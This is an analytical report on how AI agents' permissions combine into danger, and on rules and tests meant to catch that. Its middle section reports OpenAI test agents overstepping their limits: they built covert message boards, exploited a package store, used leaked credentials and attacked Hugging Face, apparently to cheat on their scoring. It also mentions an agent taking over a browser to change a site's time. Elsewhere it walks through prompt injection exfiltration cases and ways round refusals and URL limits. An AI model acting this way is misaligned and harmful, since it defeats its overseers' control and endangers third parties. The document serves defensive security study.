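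The design could hardly have shown an effect of combining permissions. In the Claude trials, the researchers had already given the agent a shell and turned off the prompts for human approval. An agent with a shell and a network connection can download, save and run a program without using any skills, so the skills may not have let it do anything new. In the control, the models had no tools, so the skills could only add text. Both experiments measured how readily a model agrees to an explicit harmful request. A test of combined permissions would give an agent ordinary work, add real tools one at a time, and record when it first did something harmful.

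Multiplying 4.05% by one of these compliance rates would therefore not give the chance of harm. On the same dropper pairs, Haiku's rate would leave the figure unchanged and Sonnet's would reduce it to zero. Neither rate measures what an agent would do if nobody asked it to install a suspicious program.

Attackers may also get around a model's refusal of an explicit request by spreading the harmful goal over several requests. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which each request looked almost harmless by itself, but the sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models.

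### Vulnerabilities and dependencies

Schneider and colleagues also cite a study of agent applications as a sign that using several tools together is a frequent cause of software vulnerabilities. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of the applications. They found that 302 of the vulnerabilities required several tools.

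Wu and colleagues built their search to find chains of tools, so the share among all vulnerabilities in agents could be quite different from the 82.7% (302) they found. An ordinary security review that looked for weak passwords or missing access controls would find a different mix of vulnerabilities.

The result is still a problem for anyone who tests each tool only with an obviously malicious request. In one example from Wu and colleagues, an agent looks for a software fix on the web, downloads it, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's program run on the user's machine. The researchers found that outside material of this kind could trigger 140 of the vulnerabilities. The other 225 required a malicious user, which is a much greater concern for a company that offers an agent to the public than for a firm whose only users are its own staff.

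A reviewer checking tools in isolation could still have blocked all 302 vulnerabilities by refusing 199 tools, a fifth of the total. Every vulnerability ended in one of these tools, which could perform a risky operation, such as running a command, on data received from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues identified them by examining each tool's code separately. But refusing all 199 would also deny them to many agents that could use them safely. In some cases, the developer could instead repair the last tool in the chain without taking any permission away from the agent.

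Wu and colleagues also tested how often an agent running GPT-5.1 could be exploited, making 500 attempts across 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities. The original attack text succeeded in 91 attempts. After the researchers altered it to get past the model's refusals, 443 succeeded. These vulnerabilities were already known to work, so neither number is a rate for agents in general, but the difference shows how much an attacker can gain by revising the attack text.

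Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of recorded runs (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%), but this figure doesn't measure how often combinations turn into harmful action. In Spera's example of a joint dependency, a travel agent's itinerary requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The runs came from two public collections of tool-use tasks, with rates of 47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other. A program found many of the dependencies, and two people who checked a tenth of the runs by hand mostly agreed with each other.

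The figure measures how often runs need capabilities that work together, which is two in five, and Spera states that it doesn't show that any safety incident occurred. A reviewer who refused every combination that produces something new, to be safe, would also stop much of the agent's ordinary work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Incidents can show what agents did with permissions outside designed tests, but agents get their access in different ways. The developer may have granted it deliberately or by mistake, or the agent may have exploited a software flaw or found a password that a stranger had left in public. Only incidents where the developer granted the access deliberately show how permissions that a reviewer approved can combine. A firm can fix a software flaw without changing the agent's permissions, but if the permissions combine badly, it has to remove or change one of them.

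The best-documented case of 2026 involved all four kinds of access. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate programs from the internet and other systems. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

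OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents a computer with tools that included a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The agents in the July tests were not supposed to have direct internet access. They got packages from an internal store called Artifactory, which could fetch them from outside.

| What the agents gained | What they used | Where the access came from |
|---|---|---|
| A message board in May | A shared login for the package store | OpenAI granted it |
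| A new message board in July | The permission to install packages | OpenAI granted it |
| Access to the internet in July | Vulnerabilities in the package store | A flaw |
| Accounts at Hugging Face | Users' credentials, found on the public internet | A leak by other people |
| Control of parts of Hugging Face's systems | Vulnerabilities there, and credentials the agents found along the way | Flaws, then stolen access |

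The message boards are the clearest example of permissions combining. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in the package store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. OpenAI says the agents did this with the login it had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability.

In late June, agents used a flaw to gain administrator rights over the store, and their activity took it out of service on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests agents could send it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had built the message board they later used to organise the attack. According to METR, building the board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that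 nobody had designed the store to prevent users from communicating through it.

The first repair fixed a flaw but left in place a combination of permissions that could produce the same channel. Two agents that can both leave visible traces in the same store can exchange messages, and a reviewer could have described that combination without knowing about any vulnerability. A reviewer who examined only one agent's permission to install packages would have had no reason to object, because one agent alone has nobody to exchange messages with.

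The channel mattered even though many of the agents held much the same permissions. Under Spera's criterion, pooling two identical lists adds nothing, so a reviewer who pooled the original permissions would have seen no new danger. But the agents used the board to share what they found. On 10 July one of them discovered 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them there, where agents in later tests could pick them up. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A reviewer who computes a closure for a group therefore has to treat anything one agent acquires as held by all of them.

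The discoveries also remained usable after the agents that made them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store and used it to regain administrator rights over it. Similarly, the office assistant could open Monday's notes on Tuesday and use a password it found there.

The rest of the attack depended on security failures. An agent reached the internet on 9 July by exploiting the package store, and the agents then needed leaked credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into Hugging Face. The incident is therefore poor evidence that a shell, a browser and a package installer would be enough to attack another company if every barrier worked as intended.

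One could argue that barriers often fail and that reviewers should plan for it. OpenAI concludes that withholding direct internet access is insufficient if agents can reach and exploit shared services. A reviewer could turn this into a composition rule: an agent that can run code and contact a service may gain access to whatever that service can reach. The rule is sensible for a model trained to find vulnerabilities and run with reduced safeguards. If it were applied to every office assistant that can run a spreadsheet program, it would flag so many harmless agents that people would soon ignore it.

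### Leaks and accidental grants

Some earlier events in OpenAI's account are harder to classify. On 13 May an agent that did have permission to use the internet went looking for a missing file and tried a Hugging Face user's token, a kind of password for programs, that was already public. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository at Hugging Face, where one agent set up a small program that could relay web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these events to the July attack.

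The result resembles the one the office assistant's firm wanted to prevent, a program running on a machine outside the firm's control. These agents didn't need their own mailbox or wallet because they used a stranger's token instead of an account. The leak was a security failure that OpenAI could not have repaired. A firm deciding whether to grant web access can't control leaked credentials, just as it can't control whether a hosting company offers a free tier. A cautious reviewer can still write a rule that web access may let an agent use accounts belonging to careless strangers.

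Agents can also be granted powerful access by accident. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser was running with full control over the machine, and used that control to change the time. A list of the agent's permissions would presumably have included a browser, which sounds modest. Only an inspection of the actual settings, like the one Chen and colleagues carried out on coding agents, would have shown how much that browser allowed.

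### How far the incident supports a rate

About 1,200 agents used the message board, but METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in the same set of experiments. Most therefore never used it, and those that did were often working on unusually hard tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had allowed them to reason for longer.

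The instructions and the surrounding software mattered even more. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, and most of the activity came from an internal model that it had trained to be persistent. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the same models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. OpenAI was testing its own product, though, and even a large reduction leaves some risk when a firm runs a great many agents.

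Agents can face impossible tasks outside hacking tests. The first agent to attack the package store, on 8 May, was trying to complete a spreadsheet. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because it relied on documents stored online and the agent had no internet access. OpenAI later found that models were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when a tool they expected was missing or broken.

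A reviewer who refuses a permission at the grant-time gate but leaves the task unchanged may give the agent a reason to look for another way to complete it. If the firm refuses the office assistant web access, it should also stop asking for online supplier comparisons, or tell the assistant to report that it can't do them.

The July message board has some independent support, but the account of May comes from OpenAI alone. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had more than a thousand full transcripts but relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

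METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. To help people decide which permissions to grant, investigators should also record what each agent could do at each step and whether its developer granted that access, deliberately or by mistake, or the agent gained it through a leak or a flaw. Without such records, a count of incidents cannot show how often approved permissions were enough to cause harm.

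## Rules that forbid named combinations

The simplest way to review permissions together is to list the combinations that no single agent may hold. For example, a firm might forbid an agent from having access to both the customer database and outside email. A reviewer compares the proposed permissions with the list and, if they include a forbidden combination, removes one of the permissions in it. A program can do this check instantly, and whoever requested the permissions can see which combination caused the refusal.

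If the list contained every minimal dangerous set, the gate would never approve a dangerous grant. There can be far too many such sets to write down, so the lists in use are short. They name combinations that have caused trouble before or describe dangerous ones by a few general properties.

### Precedents in accounting and on phones

Accountants apply such rules to people through separation of duties, which means that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. An employee who could both add suppliers to the accounts and pay them could invent a supplier and collect the money, so firms give the two jobs to different people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the principle from accounting into modern security standards, including NIST's catalogue of controls.

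Separation of duties splits a dangerous combination of jobs between two people, so the firm keeps both jobs but fraud takes two people. Microsoft recommends something similar for agents in regulated work, and cites financial firms where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that agents may be able to approve one another's requests, which amounts to approving their own. Two copies of the same model could also read the same injected text and make the same mistake.

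*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that can extend their own abilities. An agent in L3M can grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. Developers can also arrange the system so that nobody can both write and run the same program. In one example, an agent builds a program without a network connection, and a second agent runs it but cannot change it. If the arrangement includes an approval step, the approval covers the program's exact contents, so nobody can swap in a different program afterwards.

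This separation would not stop the office assistant. The assistant would write the program and the hosting company would run it, so the two roles would already be separate. But the hosting company has no reason to inspect the program as long as somebody pays for the server.

*On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel, 2009) describes Kirin, a tool that checked Android apps for forbidden combinations of permissions. Android apps at the time declared the permissions they wanted before installation, and Kirin compared each declaration with nine rules. One rule banned a single permission meant for debugging, and the others banned combinations. For instance, an app could not have all three of the permissions to detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because it could record calls and send them to an eavesdropper.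 Another rule banned the combination of precise location, internet access and starting automatically with the phone, which would let an app track the phone's owner unnoticed.

Enck and colleagues ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store, and more than 95% passed every rule. Among those that didn't, they found five apps that had dangerous functions and that users should install only with extreme caution. Another five held dangerous permissions but had reasonable uses for them. At most half of Kirin's matches therefore deserved a warning, compared with roughly one in five for SkillReact's patterns. The test provides little evidence of how much malware the rules would miss, because it used popular apps rather than known malware.

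Kirin's task was also easier than an agent reviewer's because Android had one fixed set of named permissions, whereas an agent's tools come from many companies that describe them in different ways.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule for agents forbids a single combination. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, described it in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users not to let one agent have all three of the following:

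- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data out

An attacker who can put instructions into the untrusted content can tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it to him. If any of the three is missing, this attack fails. Written as a composition rule, the trifecta is:

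Private data + untrusted content + a way out → private data in an attacker's hands

Displaying an image can be enough to leak private data. In a case Willison reported in May 2025, security researcher Omer Mayraz hid instructions in the source code of a public project on GitLab, a service where programmers store code. When a user asked GitLab's chatbot, Duo, to analyse the project, the instructions led Duo to fetch a private code change and write it in encoded form into the web address of an image. Loading the image then sent the private code to the server at that address.

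Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. The list is good evidence that the combination is exploitable and that experienced companies keep shipping products that have it, but weaker evidence of how much thieves have gained from it. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, though he expected somebody eventually would.

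A vendor can repair its own product but not a combination that a customer assembles from several companies' tools. Willison advises those customers to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to filter out malicious instructions, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through.

Kirin's rules named particular Android permissions, while the trifecta names properties that any tool might have. The trifecta also covers tools built after Willison described it, but someone has to decide which properties each tool has. Exposure to untrusted content is the hardest to judge from a list of permissions, because it depends on who can write to the places the agent reads. For example, a shared folder that holds only colleagues' work can become a source of untrusted content when someone saves a supplier's brochure in it. Wang and colleagues left this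 exposure out of the "lethal trifecta" pattern in SkillReact because they did not consider it a static capability of a skill.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from data theft to other harms that prompt injection can cause. It is named after a rule that the developers of the Chromium browser adopted in 2019. According to Willison, that rule allows Chromium code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

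Meta proposes that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a record, booking a flight or paying a deposit.

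Meta's main example is a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot may follow these instructions because it has all three properties. Removing any one property blocks the attack, and for each property Meta also gives an example of an agent that lacks it.

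| Property removed | What this means for Email-Bot | Meta's other example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A coding agent with access to production systems, which reads only material that has passed a filter based on its authorship |
| Sensitive access | It has no private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | A research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
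| Outside effects | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A travel assistant that asks before making a reservation or paying a deposit |

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or "another reliable means of validation". Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the path an attack would take.

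Meta acknowledges that the rule is not a sufficient defence against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or an attacker who uses an agent to become more capable. It also acknowledges that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. Meta calls the rule a supplement to established principles such as least privilege.

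Willison (2025), in the post series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state as well as data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can write and communicate freely, but not with "any systems that matter", for example because it runs in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

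Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more defensible but harder to apply, because the reviewer has to know in advance which systems matter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in a sandbox of roughly this kind, but they reached the internet through its package store, which had looked like routine infrastructure.

### One permission with all three properties

Email-Bot could work with a single permission, full access to its user's mailbox. That permission would let it read private data in old mail, receive untrusted text from anyone who knows the address, and send data out by email. Willison's example is an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them.

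A reviewer who looks only for combinations of two or more permissions would miss the danger of full access to a personal mailbox, which is a single permission. In the terms used earlier, it is a minimal dangerous set with one member. A reviewer who assesses each permission in isolation can catch it, but only by checking it for all three properties and not just for something like whether the agent can undo its actions.

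Other single permissions can also give an agent private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison reports attacks on Model Context Protocol connections to GitHub, which stores code; Supabase, which runs databases; and Atlassian, which sells software for tracking work. In the Supabase case, an attacker files a support ticket containing instructions. When a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions, copies secret tokens from a private table and adds them to the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

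Dividing permissions more finely can help. Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which stops the agent from writing anything back to the ticket. A firm could similarly let an agent read a mailbox but not send from it. However, each restriction works only if no other permission restores the ability it removed. An agent with a read-only mailbox and open web access has all three properties again, because it can put private text into a web form.

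### The office assistant passes both rules

The office assistant reads web pages and email from strangers, so it processes untrustworthy inputs. It can send mail, submit forms and make payments, so it can change things and communicate externally. It is less obvious whether the assistant has access to anything private or sensitive, because its mailbox is new, its container is empty and it has no company logins.

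Suppose the firm doesn't count a wallet holding 50 dollars as sensitive. Meta's example supports this, since it treats the travel assistant's deposits as outside effects, not sensitive access. The office assistant then has two of Meta's three properties and passes the Rule of Two. It also passes Willison's rule, because it has no private data to steal. Under rules 1 and 2, it can still rent a server and run a program there.

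The firm could reply that a wallet counts as sensitive because it matters to its owner. The assistant would then have all three properties, so a person would have to approve its actions, which might well stop it. But if the hosting company offers a free tier, the assistant can get a server without a wallet, pass the Rule of Two, and act without approval.

The account at the hosting company might count as a sensitive system, but the assistant doesn't have that account when the reviewer decides. The Rule of Two classifies what the agent can access at the start, so it can miss the danger from access the agent acquires later.

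Both rules target prompt injection, and Willison's is specifically about data theft. Neither Willison nor Meta claims to have solved the problem of agents gathering resources, and Meta explicitly excludes agents' own mistakes. The result means that a firm can't treat a pass as evidence that an agent's reach is acceptable, but it is no criticism of the rules as defences against prompt injection.

The assistant may not stay within the rules for long anyway. Colleagues send it spreadsheets to tidy, and the first one that lists customers or salaries gives it private data, which completes the trifecta. The reviewer correctly described the mailbox as empty, but its contents have changed without anyone at the firm changing a permission.

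Separation of duties forbids the finance agent from both changing suppliers' bank details and releasing payments. The Rule of Two allows this as long as the agent reads only trusted material, but the agent could still misread a colleague's message and pay the wrong company. A firm that wants to prevent both theft by outsiders and mistaken payments needs both rules.

### Properties that are hard to remove

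A firm that removes a property to satisfy the Rule of Two must establish that the property is really gone. Meta suggested that Email-Bot write only to trusted recipients, but an agent can leak data even by emailing its own user, seemingly the most trustworthy recipient. In May 2026, Willison reported such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker, including links that opened the user's stored files.

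Limits on which web addresses an agent can fetch have failed in similar ways. Anthropic's Claude could fetch a page only if the user had typed its exact address, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it. An attacker therefore couldn't tell Claude to put private data into a new address. Ayush Paul found a way around this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and telling Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. According to Willison, the attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links in pages it had fetched.

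A list of approved sites protects data only as well as its most permissive entry allows. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to listed addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor used injected instructions to make the agent upload the user's files to their own account on that service, with a key they supplied. A reviewer might have approved that address without further checks because it belonged to the agent's vendor.

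Untrusted text can be just as hard to keep out. Suppose one agent reads the web and saves summaries in a shared folder, while another handles private data and treats anything the firm's own agents write as trusted. Each has only two of the three properties, but an instruction on a web page can reach the second agent through a summary. Parisel proposes analysing the permissions of several agents together before anyone deploys them, so that the firm can redesign the arrangement or add an approval step.

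Meta also limits the rule to a single session, which leaves open how it applies to memory that persists between sessions. A commenter on a page that shares Meta's title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" covers changes to the agent's own stored notes. If it does, an agent with a memory has all three properties whenever it reads both untrusted pages and private data. Otherwise, an injected instruction can stay in the notes until a later session in which the agent can send email. *ASTELD* (2026) describes this risk in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, where an attacker could change the memory files so that the malicious behaviour survived a restart.

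### Useful agents and human approval

Many agents people want have all three properties. A personal assistant has to read messages from strangers, know its user's affairs and act on them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, which combines all three, reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks. According to *ASTELD*, Microsoft's security analysis identified the trifecta as part of OpenClaw's architecture rather than an ordinary bug. A gate that strictly enforced the rule would deny OpenClaw to all of those users, though most may never face an attack.

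OpenAI has taken a milder approach in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, which reached many accounts in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing network requests but doesn't try to keep malicious instructions out. Willison approves because blocking the route by which data can leave usually reduces usefulness the least, and because this limit doesn't rely on a model's judgement. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was meant only for people at higher risk, who might accept losing some functions. For everyone else, ChatGPT still has all three properties by default.

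Firms could keep such agents by requiring human approval, but people often approve dangerous requests. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own machines, but even if three times as many had refused, most would still have approved the command.

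Anthropic published these figures to support auto mode, in which its coding agent, Claude Code, works without constantly asking the user for approval. It says auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. It also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its recent models in that mode. If results like these hold up, auto mode might count as Meta's other "reliable means of validation". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such system could recognise a harmless-looking instruction to install a malicious package.

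Earlier defences also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison summarises, researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study came out in October 2025, before auto mode, so it doesn't show that auto mode would fail, but it does suggest waiting for a test in which attackers can keep trying.

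### Bans written for one company

A firm can also write prohibitions for its own tools. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes a three-layer gate for a fictional software company. An agent receives a permission only if its department may hold it, a model predicts that the current task needs it, and no forbidden combination results. The company forbids combining database reads with external email or web requests. If the first two layers approve such a pair, the third removes the email or web permission.

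This ban names two permissions rather than the trifecta's three properties, and it applies whether or not the agent reads untrusted text. It is therefore stricter, but it also covers leaks that involve no attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) observes that an agent with all three properties can cause harm while following its task. For example, it could email a supplier the wrong customer file without any malicious instructions.

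The stricter ban also stops more legitimate work. Noyan acknowledges that companies often combine database reads with requests to their own internal systems, which a ban on all web requests would block. He suggests solving this by distinguishing internal addresses from public ones.

Noyan's data contain another likely conflict. To find out what employees would ask for, he had a language model write 600 tasks for the company's six departments. In the first version, 46 tasks needed a permission that the department could not hold. One correction let the Data and Analytics department make web requests, because analysts fetch outside data to enrich their reports. Those analysts also use the company's database, so the ban would block a report that used both sources.

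Noyan's paper proposes the gate but doesn't test it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a gate with the same three layers and finds that removing one permission in a forbidden pair before a task begins can take away something the task legitimately needs. It recommends setting the first two layers in advance and enforcing the prohibitions while the agent works, but doesn't test that version.

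Granting the office assistant permissions task by task would also make it safer. Comparing suppliers needs web access, arranging appointments needs the mailbox, and tidying spreadsheets needs code execution. Buying something needs web access and the wallet, and perhaps the mailbox for a receipt. None of these tasks needs all four permissions, so each could run with a safe set. The firm would still have to stop the assistant from carrying accounts and passwords between tasks.

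### Combinations missing from the list

A list that bans particular permissions needs an entry for each substitute, such as code execution in place of web requests, including substitutes that arrive later with new tools. One alternative is to list the combinations agents may have and refuse all others, including those nobody has considered. Noyan suggests that a model could derive the authorised combinations from the company's policy and its descriptions of expected work. This approach protects well against unfamiliar requests, but the office assistant's request is familiar. If the firm describes the assistant's whole job, which uses all four permissions, the model would probably authorise the dangerous set.

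A list can also fail to block a danger that its author understood. Suppose the firm has read rule 2 and forbids any agent from holding a hosting account, money and code execution together. The office assistant requests web access, a mailbox, a wallet and code execution. The ban doesn't apply because the request doesn't include a hosting account, but the assistant then opens one itself. The ban would have worked if the reviewer had computed the closure of the request and compared that with the list, because the closure includes a hosting account.

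## Testing the whole agent before the grant

A list of forbidden combinations covers only the dangers that people have already thought of. A reviewer can look for others by running the agent in a test environment with all the permissions it would receive and seeing what it can do with them.

Such a test can find routes that people miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a project in which a model found how an ordinary user of a shared computer system could reach other users' work and data. The attack chained five independent steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI says that its engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but that a routine review would probably have missed it.

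To test the office assistant, the firm might set up a mailbox, a container, a wallet of play money and some imitation websites. The test can find only what this setup allows, so if none of the websites rents out servers, the assistant can't rent one. Testing on the live internet would remove that limit, but the assistant might then rent a real server. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends making the test environment as close to real use as possible, while weighing realism against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, a researcher typed in the model's web commands by hand, so the model could deal with real companies and a person could stop it at any point. This method would be far too slow for hundreds of runs.

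The tester must also decide what task to give the assistant. If the tester tells it to rent a server and it succeeds, the firm knows it can do so. The firm can learn how often the assistant rents one unprompted by having the tester give it only ordinary office work. AISI's best-known tests give the agent a harmful goal, so they measure what it can do, not what it would choose to do.

### Single skills and whole chains

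RepliBench is AISI's set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without human help. The tests include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

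The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They were weaker at copying themselves onto the rented machines and keeping their access to them. AISI therefore thought they were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it warns that the tests are simpler than the real tasks. This is less reassuring for the office assistant's firm, which wants to prevent any program from running on an outside machine. Uploading a small program is much easier than copying a large model, and to do it the assistant would mostly need the skills the models were already good at.

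Tests of separate skills don't show how often an agent will complete a whole chain. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the agent must complete all of them, and its success at each step is independent of the others. Its chance of finishing is its success rate per step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.90³² ≈ 3%

0.98³² ≈ 52%

On a long chain of steps, an agent that succeeds at 90% of them almost never finishes, while one that succeeds at 98% finishes about half the time. A short chain gives much less protection. If renting a server takes the office assistant six steps and it succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it will finish 53% of the time.

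AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and allows up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run.

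In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which each test one skill in isolation. A reviewer who treated 73% as the success rate for each of the range's 32 steps would have expected about one completion in 24,000 attempts. The prediction fails because many of the steps are easier than the expert tasks and because an agent can retry a step or look for another route. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps shows how much small changes in skill affect a long chain, but it can't replace testing the agent on the whole chain.

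Scores on separate skills can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On the 32-step range, it did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI can't tell from the results whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill it needed at that point or was unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to a reviewer because, if the agent lacked only one skill, one new tool could let it get past the obstacle and complete many later steps it had never reached.

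### How quickly the results changed

The results on AISI's ranges changed several times in 2026.

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | The same newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
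| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested. If the 32 steps were independent, the success rate per step would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% for completions to go from three in ten to six. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts each time. But the newer version finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release. If a vendor updates a model without changing its name, a firm that uses it could therefore miss such a jump unless it asks the vendor about updates or repeats its tests.

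Zero Energy is a harder range with stronger security. AISI planted a route for the agent to find in The Last Ones, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the new range had no planted route. The agents had to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and that an unrelated fault cut the other one short. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

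AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, so the result doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also describes an error in the range's router that let the agents reach protected internal services directly. Outside specialists had helped to build the range and review its security design, but the error was still there when the agents ran on it. The error makes the test a less useful measure of the models, but it shows how an agent can find a route that reviewers overlooked.

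AISI made a forecast that turned out to be wrong, which should worry any reviewer who relies on an agent being unable to do something. If the office assistant repeatedly fails to complete the hosting company's sign-up form in April, a newer model may complete it every time by December.

A test result can also become outdated without any change to the model. AISI found that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and that a better harness raised one model's score on its cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. A firm should therefore test the agent with the harness it will use in deployment and at least as large a token budget as it will have there.

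### What a clean test proves

Suppose the firm gives the office assistant 300 independent runs of ordinary work and sees no harm in any of them. If p is the true chance of harm per run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

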